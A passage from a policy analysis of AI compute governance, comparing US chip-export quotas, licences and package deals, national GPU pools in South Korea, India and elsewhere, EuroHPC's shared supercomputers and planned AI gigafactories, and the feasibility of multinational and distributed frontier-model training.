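Most European and Asian allies are therefore better off than under either of the other schemes, since no American rule limits how many chips they can buy for ordinary use. The five named countries face more uncertainty because the Framework's ceilings are gone. A Malaysian company applying for a licence, for example, has no published figure to indicate how many chips officials are likely to approve.

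### Packages instead of chips

The administration also promotes exports it favours. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Consortia of companies would propose "full-stack" packages that combine chips, models, applications and security. The government would select some of these packages and support them with loans or other finance, faster export licences and diplomatic help.

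The Commerce Department was supposed to ask for proposals by October 2025, but early in 2026 IFP found that it was months behind. IFP supports the programme but doubts that financing will be its main attraction. The two agencies likely to provide the financing have about $305 billion to commit over six years, and they also have to fund roads, power stations and mines. American hyperscalers expect to invest more than twice that amount in 2026 alone.

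American officials spent a year in intensive talks with the United Arab Emirates before the chip agreements of May 2025, and they can't give dozens of countries that much attention. IFP also thinks the government should drop the consortium requirement for American companies working without foreign partners, because a large company can supply a whole package alone, while a group has to agree on who leads it and who bears the losses.

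A package does not add to the supply of chips, and a faster licence does not help a German buyer who doesn't need one. It would help much more in Brazil and Indonesia, which now need licences and are two of the markets IFP wanted the programme to put first. The exemption for American companies in those countries also favours the kind of package IFP prefers, in which an American cloud company owns the machines and local customers rent time on them. Indonesia would get computing power quickly under such a package, but it would not own any of the machines.

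### Quotas, licences and packages compared

In principle, a quota is the most predictable of the three. The Framework gave figures for three years, and BIS promised in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* to publish a running total for each country. A government could have seen from the total how much of its quota was left, but a company could still have found that a local rival had used up the remainder. BIS tried to discourage speculative claims by requiring a purchase order with each application, though the order could be conditional on approval.

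A fixed quota also depends on a forecast, and this one would have looked small by 2026. The cap on H200 sales to China avoids this problem because it rises with American sales. A similar formula for allies would have kept pace with new chips without a forecast of how large the frontier would be in 2027.

Licences give buyers much less warning. BIS released its November rule on the 15th and it took effect on the 19th, while developers plan data centres years ahead. The Commerce Secretary can also add more countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. A signed package might offer more certainty, though the buyer may wait a long time for it to be signed. A government that has lent money to a project has a reason to allow the chip exports it needs.

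The Framework left gaps in how country quotas were enforced. Thirty buyers each making the largest licence-free purchase could have imported 807 million TPP in a single year, more than the country's three-year ceiling. Exporters relied on each buyer to certify its own total, so a smuggler could have split a large order among several shell companies. Chips that a country lost, damaged or resold also stopped counting towards the ceiling, so the country could have replaced them even if the "lost" chips were in China.

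Licensing lets officials examine each buyer and set conditions, but they need enough staff to review every order and check compliance afterwards. Enforcement is easiest when an American company runs the machines, as in many packages, because the company can see who its customers are and cut them off. That control also makes such packages unattractive to a government that wants computing power it can rely on during a dispute with Washington.

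The three methods leave different amounts of room for bargaining. Under a quota, countries bargain mainly over which tier they belong to and which assurances will raise their limit. Licensing lets Washington ask for something with each application, and a package is negotiated from the start. 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* quotes a department statement from March 2026 that officials were discussing "formalizing" the approach behind the Middle East agreements. For allies, that could mean terms like the draft's requirement for matching investment.

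Bargaining favours countries that have something to offer. The Emirates have capital, land and cheap energy, and could hope to negotiate far more than 50,000 H100s. Estonia has little that the United States needs. It might well have done better under the Framework's ceiling, which was ample for a country of 1.4 million people, than with an invitation to match American investments.

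## National compute pools: how governments share out the chips they pay for

A government can also buy chips, or time on them, and choose which universities and start-ups use them. This arrangement is a national compute pool. It requires only a budget and a way to choose among applicants, not emergency powers or export controls, and private sellers keep serving their other customers.

CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counts 185 "sovereign AI" projects as of June 2026, meaning initiatives that a government ties to national strategic interests and backs with substantial public money. About 59 percent provide infrastructure, such as supercomputers, GPU clusters and schemes for access to computing time. Governments announced more of these in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. NVIDIA supplies the GPUs for 45 percent of them. Governments that pool these chips can choose who uses them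 at home but still have to wait for NVIDIA to deliver them.

### Where the machines come from

Some states own their machines outright. Japan's main public AI machine, ABCI 3.0, has 6,128 NVIDIA H200s and opened to users in January 2025, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). The UK's AI Research Resource began with two university machines: Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 NVIDIA chips, and Dawn in Cambridge, with about 1,000 Intel GPUs.

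South Korea pays cloud companies to buy and run GPUs. In June 2026 the science ministry chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group to supply about 10,000 more for 2 trillion won, or about $1.5 billion (최, 2026, *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*). The government reserves only part of each purchase for its own programmes. It has bought about 22,800 GPUs in two rounds and will have 16,832 of them to hand out in 2027.

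India has mostly paid for hours of GPU use. Through the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees, companies bid to offer GPUs and the government covers part of each approved user's bill. Fourteen companies have won bids, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). After three rounds, the lowest bids averaged about 115 rupees per GPU-hour. Users pay about 65 rupees, less than one US dollar, according to Sahdev's *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026).

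The American pool, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), uses machines owned by other organisations. The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in 2024, with computing time and services from federal agencies and private companies. Kelley (2026) reported in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* that the foundation launched an operations centre in September 2026 to expand access.

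These arrangements differ in who pays when a GPU sits idle. A state that owns its machines bears the whole cost. Under India's original terms, the supplier bore it, because the government paid only for hours that someone used. Suppliers disliked this, and in the latest round, for 10,000 new GPUs, the government will buy five years of time in advance and hand it out as people apply. If that means every hour on every GPU, the government would be buying 438 million GPU-hours, which at the earlier average bid would cost about 50 billion rupees, nearly half the mission's budget.

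### From application to withdrawal

A small South Korean trial in autumn 2026, described in *최신 엔비디아 B300 GPU 480장 산·학·연에 '첫' 지원* (최, 2026), is a simple example of how a pool works. The National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), which runs the country's pool, offered 480 NVIDIA B300s to small firms, start-ups, universities and research institutes. Large companies could not apply. Each successful project got one to four eight-GPU servers for 43 days from 30 October. Users connect to the servers remotely.

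Awards are easiest to compare in GPU-hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they are available. The largest award in the trial was about 33,000 GPU-hours (32 × 43 × 24), and the smallest was about 8,300.

NIPA waived users' share of the cost during the trial because it was still testing the machines. South Korean AI companies told 메트로신문 that the cost of using GPUs and ease of access mattered more to them than how many the government had secured (*GPU 1만장 시대 열리지만…AI 기업들 "비용 부담은 여전"*, 2026). But free GPUs encourage people to ask for more than they need, and even a small charge gives users a reason to return what they are not using.

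For 2027, NIPA will also judge whether applicants have training data and staff who can operate the machines, according to *정부, 내년 첨단 GPU 1.6만장 푼다…저활용 물량 회수·재배분* (이, 2026). This should reduce idle time. It also favours organisations that already have an AI team, although one argument for a public pool is that it helps those that don't.

NIPA will monitor use after the award. If a project uses less than 20 percent of its GPUs' capacity for two months in a row, it must explain why, and the GPUs may be reassigned after a review. This resembles the graduated sanctions described by Elinor Ostrom, the political economist whose principles for managing shared resources Garrido-Merchán applies to AI. Ostrom also found that lasting arrangements usually let users help write the rules. South Korea does this only to a small extent, by asking trial users for comments before it settles next year's terms.

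Twenty percent is a low threshold, since a team with 1,000 GPUs could leave three quarters of them idle and keep them all. A much higher threshold would also be flawed, because users at risk of losing GPUs can always run pointless jobs to keep them.

### Five programmes compared

| Programme | Known size | Who can use it | Largest known awards | Measured use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | More than 38,000 GPUs on offer | Start-ups, researchers, universities and chosen model developers | About 4,000 GPUs for six months, to Sarvam | No rate available, but an official calls uptake too low |
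| South Korea's government GPUs | 10,104 allotted by September 2026 | Chosen model developers, ministries' projects, companies, universities and institutes | About 1,000 GPUs for six months, to each of three teams | 51.5 percent in September 2026 |
| UK AI Research Resource | About 6,500 GPUs in 2025 | Researchers and smaller companies | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| US NAIRR | Contributed machines and cloud time, with no single GPU count | Researchers and teachers at American institutions | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
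| Japan's ABCI 3.0 | 6,128 GPUs | Companies, universities and public institutes | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |

The sizes are not strictly comparable. An Intel GPU in Cambridge differs from a B200 in Seoul, and India's figure counts the chips suppliers have offered, regardless of who is using them. Prabhakar and colleagues add that a machine's size does not show whether outsiders can get time on it.

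The ratio of requests to supply would be the best simple measure of how scarce a pool is, but no comparable ratio is available for any of the five. South Korea comes closest. In October 2026 Kim Woo-young, a member of its parliament, released a table of how much applicants to several schemes requested, received and used, as 남 and 한 (2026) reported in *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백*. Even complete figures could mislead, because applicants probably inflate their requests for cheap GPUs, much as buyers inflate orders for scarce chips. A programme could correct for this by publishing how much time the applicants who passed its review requested and later used.

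India's figures show that the number of GPUs in a national pool can be a poor guide to how much computing time the government has approved. By August 2026 it had approved 237 projects for 9.3 million subsidised GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,000 GPUs running continuously would provide that much time in about ten days.

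The total evidently leaves out at least some of the companies building national models. When India chose the start-up Sarvam in 2025, it promised the company about 4,000 GPUs for six months. That is 17.5 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the figure for all 237 projects. Even with Sarvam's award added, the total is only about 8 percent of what 38,000 GPUs could provide in a year.

### How "national priority" becomes a rule

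Officials usually divide the pool by purpose and let applicants compete within each part. They rarely give an application points for national importance. South Korea divides its GPUs among homegrown AI models, national AI projects, and research by companies, universities and institutes, so a hospital project put forward by a ministry never competes directly with a university physics group. The most important decision is the political one of how large to make each part.

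The British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 proposed relying more on individual judgement. Programme directors would have wide freedom to give large amounts of computing time to projects of national importance. A director can act faster than a committee, but rejected applicants will find it harder to tell why they lost.

South Korea's contest to build a national AI model has the most explicit scoring. In August 2026 the ministry cut the field from four teams to three: LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026) gives the weights and results.

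| Part of the score | Maximum | Average of four teams | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Expert panel | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

The users' scores had the smallest weight but the widest gap, so they could affect the ranking more than the expert panel's scores, which were close together. The losing team, Motif Technologies, did well on international benchmarks but less well on usability. Officials said that no single part decided the result and that a different team came first in each. They did not publish the teams' individual scores, so outsiders can't check how much different weights would have mattered. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, which supplied most of the benchmark score, whether any team had tuned its model to the tests, and the firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

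Each winner gets about 1,000 B200s for six months. Equal allotments should at least make the next round fairer, because the teams used different kinds of GPU earlier in the contest, as 한 (2026) reports in *'국가대표 AI' 3파전 돌입…정예팀에 B200 3천장 푼다*. The three teams together hold about 30 percent of the GPUs that the government had handed out by September. Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused* reports 215 projects, which leaves the others with an average of about 33 GPUs each.

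Concentrating the GPUs this way is defensible, because an even division would rule out large training runs. But some of the winners may not have needed public help. SK Telecom bought its own GPUs for its first model in the contest and has announced plans to acquire 50,000 more. It also leads one of three groups that will share 512 B200s to build a public AI service, according to Telecompaper's *SKT, KT, Kakao consortia selected for national 'AI for All' project*. This doesn't show that officials favoured the company improperly, but a contest that rewards the best existing model will tend to help companies that could already afford to build one. Upstage's success shows that smaller companies can win too.

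The next contest may favour well-funded applicants even more. The government plans to spend 3.9 trillion won in 2027 on 10,000 of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin GPUs for a new project to build a leading model, and participating companies will have to match the state's investment with private money (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). A matching rule tests whether private investors believe in a project, but it also excludes applicants who turned to a public pool because they had no such investors.

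Governments have also begun to ask for shares in the companies they help. South Korea will contribute to the new project through an equity investment. India plans to take 1 to 2 percent of Sarvam in return for subsidised computing time, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*. At the $1.5 billion valuation in Sarvam's funding round, that stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. Such a stake gives taxpayers a return if the company succeeds, but it also gives the officials who run the pool a financial interest in one of the applicants.

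### What one award can train

A South Korean finalist's award of 1,000 B200s for six months comes to

1,000 × 182.5 × 24 = 4.38 million GPU-hours

The ministry values it at about 40 billion won, the cost of renting the same GPUs. That is about 9,100 won, or nearly $7, per GPU-hour.

How large a model this can train depends on how many calculations the model needs. A common rule of thumb is

operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens

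A model's active parameters are the adjustable numbers it uses to process each token, which is a piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. According to CNAS, SK Telecom's first model in the contest, A.X K1, has 33 billion active parameters and learned from about 10 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

SK Telecom trained the model on between 1,024 and 1,536 H200s for about 73 days, or 1.8 million to 2.7 million GPU-hours. The same work would take about 280,000 GPU-hours at the H200's peak 8-bit speed, so the company got roughly 10 to 15 percent of the chips' theoretical maximum. GPUs lose time waiting for memory and for one another, and some steps need slower, more precise arithmetic.

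A B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H200. If a finalist gets the same fraction of peak speed from both chips, its award equals about 10 million H200-hours, enough for four or five training runs the size of A.X K1. The finalist could instead train one model with about 130 billion active parameters on as much text as A.X K1 used. Teams also need chip time for experiments, failed runs and later adjustments, so two full runs may be more realistic.

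| Award | GPU-hours | What it could train |
|---|---|---|
| 8 B300s for 43 days | 8,300 | Adjustments to an existing model |
| 32 B300s for 43 days | 33,000 | A model with 7 billion parameters, on about a trillion tokens |
| 1,000 B200s for six months | 4.38 million | Four or five models the size of A.X K1 |

India's 237 projects average about 39,000 GPU-hours each, close to the largest award in the South Korean trial. Most of the chips in India's first round were older and slower H100s, so an average Indian project could probably train a small model or adapt a larger one, but it could not build a national model.

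### Idle machines

"Use" can mean at least three things: a GPU has a user, is running a job, or is doing useful arithmetic near its peak speed. Officials and critics often mean different ones. A science ministry official said that nearly all of South Korea's government GPUs had users, so they were not going to waste in the first sense. 한 (2026) reported in *최형두 의원 "정부 GPU 26만장 중 81%는 기업 계획…실제 가동 따져야"* that the average rate of use was still only 26.8 percent in March 2026 and 51.5 percent in September.

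The September figure is less alarming than it looks because researchers prepare data and study results between runs. The ministry says that even skilled users reach only 50 to 60 percent utilization. If 60 percent is a realistic limit, perfect management would free the equivalent of about 850 of the 10,104 GPUs. Google's internal pools were busier, but Google may measure use differently and has far more jobs waiting to fill idle time.

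The slow start was more wasteful. Officials took about six months to go from the purchase contract to the first allotments, and users took another five months to reach 50 percent. Part of the delay came from reserving GPUs for the teams in the government's national model contest. 2,232 of those GPUs, more than a fifth of the pool, had no work before August, and the government reassigned them to companies, universities and institutes.

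A separate scheme, in which the government rents GPUs from cloud companies for smaller users, did worse. Of the 478 GPUs it allotted in 2026, 350 were in use less than half the time, and the 2025 figures were similar. The ministry told 남 and 한 that use varies too much for a simple judgement, but did not explain how it calculates the usage rate. A lack of skilled staff is one plausible cause. In a 2023 survey of 2,354 South Korean AI companies, 82 percent reported a staff shortage, which they rated a more serious problem than a shortage of computing power. Companies may well answer differently after three more years of rising demand for chips.

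In India, reports of low demand for chips and of difficulty getting them appeared within two weeks of each other. On 12 October 2026, a senior official said there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" and that the government would let suppliers sell GPU time to customers anywhere in the world. On 25 October, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that the country's AI companies were struggling to secure chips, memory and power.

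Both may be true. A start-up that wants the newest chips, or wants to own them, gets little help from an hour on an H100. Approval may also take longer than a young company can wait. Selling idle time abroad keeps suppliers in business, but they can charge foreign customers more than the prices they bid. Unless their contracts reserve capacity for Indian users, the cheap hours could disappear when demand at home recovers. Buying five years of time in advance would prevent that, but taxpayers would pay for any hours that nobody wants.

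Sahdev argues that the mission spends too much on compute, which takes more than 40 percent of its budget. He says computing gets cheaper every year without government help, while good data in India's many languages does not. Computing has generally become cheaper over its history, but the rental price of an H100 rose in 2026. The low uptake supports his conclusion for a different reason, which is that spending more on GPUs does little for researchers who have no suitable data to train on.

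Models from India's programme include two from Sarvam, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and a speech system from Gnani.AI. South Korea's contest has produced several large models, though no team scored above 30 out of 40 on the August benchmarks. It is unclear how much these models depended on public GPUs, since at least one company, SK Telecom, built its first entry in the South Korean contest without them.

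### Late deliveries and large headlines

South Korea paid early for its GPUs but has not received them quickly. In June 2026 the government signed agreements for 9,704 GPUs, and in July it paid half the money in advance. By 8 October the three cloud companies had received 2,608, or 27 percent, and Samsung SDS had received none. Another 4,064 were due later in October, and the last are due in February 2027. When doubts arose in the autumn over whether Jensen Huang would remain NVIDIA's chief executive, NIPA asked the company whether it would still deliver. NVIDIA said it would, according to 이.

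Governments tend to announce the largest available number, which makes the delays easy to miss. South Korea said in October 2025 that it would secure 260,000 GPUs. About 210,000 of these were in plans announced by Naver, Samsung, SK Telecom and Hyundai, which have signed no agreement with the government to carry them out. The state's share was 50,000, and in October 2026 the ministry said it had secured about 35,000. That figure included GPUs still on order and counted newer models as a larger number of B200s. The GPUs that researchers and companies were already using came from a batch of 13,100.

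Most of these details are public only because members of parliament asked for them. Choi Hyung-du, an opposition member of the science committee, obtained the delivery figures and wants the government to report separately how many GPUs it has ordered, received and put into use.

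## Shared machines: compute pools owned by several states

Countries that can't afford a large machine can buy part of one. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body in Luxembourg, has arranged such purchases since 2018 and is the best working example of a compute pool funded by several states. Its board consists of the European Commission, 38 participating states and three private members, according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026). Three EU programmes give it about €4.1 billion, and national governments match the EU's contributions.

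JUPITER, EuroHPC JU's largest machine, is in Germany and has roughly the computing power of 24,000 H100s. It ranked fifth on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers in November 2026. The next large machine, Alice Recoque in France, will arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

### Machine time in proportion to money

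EuroHPC owns its largest machines and pays up to half their cost. A national computing centre runs each machine, and the host state, alone or with partners, pays the rest of the cost. Under EuroHPC's founding regulation, the EU's share of a machine's time matches its share of the cost, and the contributing states divide the remaining time in proportion to what each paid. The Commission holds half the votes on decisions about each of these machines, and the states that paid for it split the other half by contribution, so the Commission can block a decision but can't pass one alone.

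Suppose a machine with 10,000 GPUs costs €400 million over its lifetime.

| Contributor | Payment | Share of time | GPU-hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | €200 million | 50% | 43.8 million |
| Host state | €120 million | 30% | 26.3 million |
| Larger partner | €60 million | 15% | 13.1 million |
| Smaller partner | €20 million | 5% | 4.4 million |

Finland and ten partners, including Estonia, Norway and Switzerland, share the LUMI supercomputer. A smaller partner gets about as much computing time each year as one finalist in South Korea's national model contest gets in six months, and could not have bought a comparable machine for €20 million.

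Each state chooses users for its own share, so the partners do not have to agree whether a Finnish climate model matters more than an Estonian language model. The EU's half is open to applicants from all participating states, including those that paid nothing towards the machine.

EuroHPC also oversees 19 AI Factories in 16 countries, which combine supercomputers with technical help for companies. Start-ups and small firms can apply for free computing time. Eligible applicants receive up to 5,000 GPU-hours on a first-come, first-served basis. Requests for up to 50,000 get a quick review, and experts score larger ones. Fifty thousand GPU-hours is about 70 GPUs for a month, which is more than the largest award in South Korea's autumn trial but only about 1 percent of what each South Korean finalist receives. Most AI Factory users can therefore adapt a model or train a small one, but can't build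 one that competes with the leading American systems.

### What the gigafactories change

The EU's planned AI gigafactories are meant to fill that gap. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set a minimum of 75,000 H100-equivalents for a medium site and 100,000 for a large one, three to four times JUPITER's size. There would be up to four medium sites and three large ones, and they would open with far fewer chips. The June information session gave these preliminary figures:

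| | Each medium site | Each large site | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| H100-equivalents at full scale | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| EU money for opening | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| Further EU money foreseen | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |

A medium gigafactory would therefore open at about the size of JUPITER. Member states would match the EU's money, bringing the public total to €10 billion, a third of the €30 billion headline figure. Only the first €1 billion from the EU is firm, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The rest depends on an EU budget that begins in 2028.

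The gigafactories would also differ in ownership, as private consortia would build and own them and governments would jointly buy computing time. This would protect taxpayers from owning outdated chips but give them less control. A public body made up of the Commission and the paying states would oversee each site, and the site's lead company would have to be under EU control. International hyperscalers could still be major customers and run their own part of the capacity.

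States would also pool less for AI gigafactories than they do now for supercomputers. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, a member state's commitment supports a gigafactory on its own territory. Estonia could buy a share of a Finnish supercomputer, but its gigafactory money has to support a site in Estonia.

Public purchases of computing time look too small to keep the machines busy. If time costs €2 per GPU-hour, the first €200 million of EU and national money for a medium site buys 100 million GPU-hours, enough to keep its 25,000 GPUs busy for about five and a half months. The €800 million expected later would keep 75,000 GPUs busy for a little over seven months. Investors would have to find other customers for the rest of the chips' working lives.

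Bernhard's *Ausverkauft* reports that Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, Timotheus Höttges, set conditions for bidding on the EU project because the tender promised too little use of the chips. The company's own AI data centre in Munich had sold out, and it was doubling the number of chips there. German demand for GPUs is evidently strong, so his doubts seem to be about the project's terms and scale.

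### From 76 proposals to the first deadline

The European Commission had received 76 proposals for AI gigafactories at 60 sites in 16 member states by the time an informal call, which cost nothing to answer, closed on 20 June 2025 (*Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories*, 2025). The legal basis took effect in January 2026. The formal call followed on 30 July, with bids due on 12 November.

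The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* lists eighteen member states as signatories of the joint purchasing agreement. The nine not listed include the Netherlands, Belgium and Austria.

In October the deadline moved to 3 December after no bids arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is weak evidence of low interest, because bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days. The next delay is more informative. On 5 November, EuroHPC gave bidders for medium sites until 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The deadline for large sites remained 3 December.

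One cross-border bid for an AI gigafactory is public. Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia, the AI cloud providers Nscale and Verda, and the energy-storage company Skeleton announced in November that they would bid together (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026). They plan to spread the machines across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026). The tender requires at least one site in such a project to reach full gigafactory size, so the other countries would host smaller additions.

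In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU expected to select winners in early 2027 and open the sites within 18 months, by around mid-2028. The medium sites will probably open later, because their bids are now due almost three months after the original deadline.

### The Oxford blueprint for mid-sized countries

EuroHPC's pools serve many users with separate projects. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes using shared machines to build one leading model. Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative published it in November 2025 for "AI bridge powers", countries with skilled researchers and some computing power but not enough to stay at the frontier alone.

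The economic argument for sharing machines is that training a model costs the same whether it serves five million people or five hundred million. Ten countries that each train a similar model pay for the same work ten times, but together they could pay once and each get a copy. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay to run its own copy.

The partnership would have a few core research sites and use computers in several countries. Members could contribute money, machines, data or staff, and their rights to use the AI models might depend on what they gave. Members would oversee the project, but its managers would make daily decisions without waiting for every government to agree. The blueprint follows the examples of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus.

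It also argues that the talent exists, because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes researchers from these other countries who now work for American companies, so it measures how many might be persuaded to move. Those companies can offer very high pay and more chips.

Abecassis and colleagues conclude that existing, planned and achievable computing capacity is "likely" to be enough for frontier models over the next few years, though members would probably need to invest much more to keep up. They assumed that Alice Recoque would be available in 2026 and five gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, but neither assumption held.

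### Whether the pooled chips would be enough

Converting chips into training calculations makes the claim easier to check. If a training run achieves 40 percent of an H100's peak 16-bit speed, one chip completes about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. The 40 percent figure is generous, since SK Telecom's run achieved a good deal less.

For comparison, Amazon said in October 2025 that Project Rainier, the cluster it built for Anthropic around the Indiana site, had nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Based on the published speeds of both chips, that is as much computing power as about 340,000 H100s.

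| Machines | H100-equivalents | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| One large gigafactory at full scale | 100,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁶ |
| All seven gigafactories at opening | 220,000 | 7.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Project Rainier, October 2025 | 340,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| All seven gigafactories at full scale | 600,000 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |

Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. If all seven gigafactories opened in 2028 and spent their first 100 days on a single training run, they could just about match that total. Their combined computing power would be less than that of one American company's cluster in 2025.

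Leading training runs will have grown by then. A forecast discussed below puts the largest possible run in 2030 at 10²⁹ operations. If growth is steady between Grok 4 and that figure, a leading run in mid-2028 would need about 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations, which is 16 times what the seven sites could perform at opening and about six times what they could at full scale.

The blueprint's cost projections also look low. It projected that the hardware for a leading cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. NVIDIA expects each generation of equipment at the Ohio campus to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. Some of those chips will run models for customers instead of training them, but that can't explain such a large gap. Abecassis and colleagues warn, however, that their method is unreliable, and they cite much higher forecasts.

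The best argument for a pooled project is that it doesn't need to match the leading companies' spending. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, and the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the leading models for far less money. A pooled project could well train a useful model that its members control. But the leading companies also benefit from better algorithms, so the argument is stronger for staying a year or two behind than for catching up.

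Members would also have to compare that result with free open models. The blueprint warns that governments may stop companies from releasing their best models openly, which would widen the gap between open and closed models. That hadn't happened by December 2026, when Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed ones. A European ministry might not trust a Chinese model with sensitive work, but for many other uses a partnership would have to offer something better than the free models.

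The largest practical obstacle is that nobody has promised the gigafactories to such a project. Their owners will sell computing time to companies, leaving only part of it for public buyers. A partnership would need to build its own sites or arrange years in advance to reserve whole gigafactories for months.

### Training one model in several countries

The totals above add up chips in different places, which can train one model together only if their computers exchange results throughout the run. Sharing time on separate machines doesn't require this communication. A Polish team can use a computer in Finland while an Italian team uses one in Spain.

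When several sites train a model together, each usually holds a copy of the model and trains it on different text. At each step, every site processes a batch of text and calculates how each parameter should change. The sites then average their changes and update their copies, which keeps the copies identical but means every site has to wait for the slowest one.

If two sites train a model with 400 billion parameters and store the change to each parameter in two bytes, each site must send 800 gigabytes at every exchange. This example assumes that a step takes 10 seconds of computing and that the sites do no other work during an exchange.

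| Link between the sites | Time per exchange | Time spent computing, exchanging every step | Time spent computing, exchanging every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 64 seconds | 14% | 94% |
| 1 terabit per second | 6.4 seconds | 61% | 99% |
| 10 terabits per second | 0.64 seconds | 94% | almost 100% |

Distance matters much less than bandwidth here. Light takes about 17 milliseconds to travel through fibre from Helsinki to Lisbon, a tiny fraction of a 10-second training step. Distance does matter when engineers split a single copy of the model among many chips, because those chips exchange data many times within each step. Each copy therefore has to fit inside one site.

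Companies with their own fibre already train AI models across several sites. Google trained Gemini Ultra in several data centres in 2023 and found its network fast enough to keep them synchronised. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked sites in Wisconsin and Georgia, about 700 miles apart, to work on the same jobs. A European partnership could do the same between a few large sites. Dedicated fibre is expensive, but it would cost little compared with the chips.

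With slower connections, the sites have to communicate less often. Their copies of the model then drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them after too much drift can make the model worse. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, lets each site train for hundreds of steps alone. The sites then average their total changes, and a second algorithm uses that average to update the shared model. In DeepMind's tests, eight groups of chips did as well as if they had exchanged results at every step, while communicating 500 times less. Those models had at most 400 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Later versions send the changes a piece at a time while training continues and round the numbers to fewer digits.

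The start-up Prime Intellect used this approach in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens. The run used as many as 112 H100s on three continents, which were computing 83 percent of the time. As of spring 2026, the largest openly documented run over ordinary internet connections was Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens.

| Model | Machines | Approximate operations |
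|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Three continents, over the internet | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | Many contributors, over the internet | 5 × 10²³ |
| A.X K1, from SK Telecom | A conventional GPU cluster | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Gemini Ultra | Several data centres, over Google's network | 5 × 10²⁵ |

Training Covenant-72B took about a quarter as much computation as SK Telecom's first contest model and about a thousandth as much as Grok 4. These projects had little money, so their results don't show whether the method would work on a frontier model. A government would take a large risk by being the first to try.

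Some work is easier to divide. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Distant machines can generate the attempts and need a fresh copy of the model only occasionally. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in 2025. A pool could also do its main training at one large site and use smaller sites to generate attempts, run experiments and serve users. That would suit the proposed Nordic-Baltic gigafactory better than dividing the main run among four countries.

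Countries can also train a model together without moving their data. Abecassis and colleagues cite a project between France's national computing agency and the University of Bristol in which each side trains on its own data and shares only the changes to the model. But each site holds a full copy of the model, so every country that joins adds a place from which someone could steal it.

### Belfield's American-led partnership

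The last proposal in Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (dated September 2024, released July 2025) is a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading AI and chip companies to train the most advanced models. They would use a single cluster in the United States, guarded by American security agencies. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks a distributed cluster would be slower, more vulnerable to theft and harder to monitor for secret training runs.

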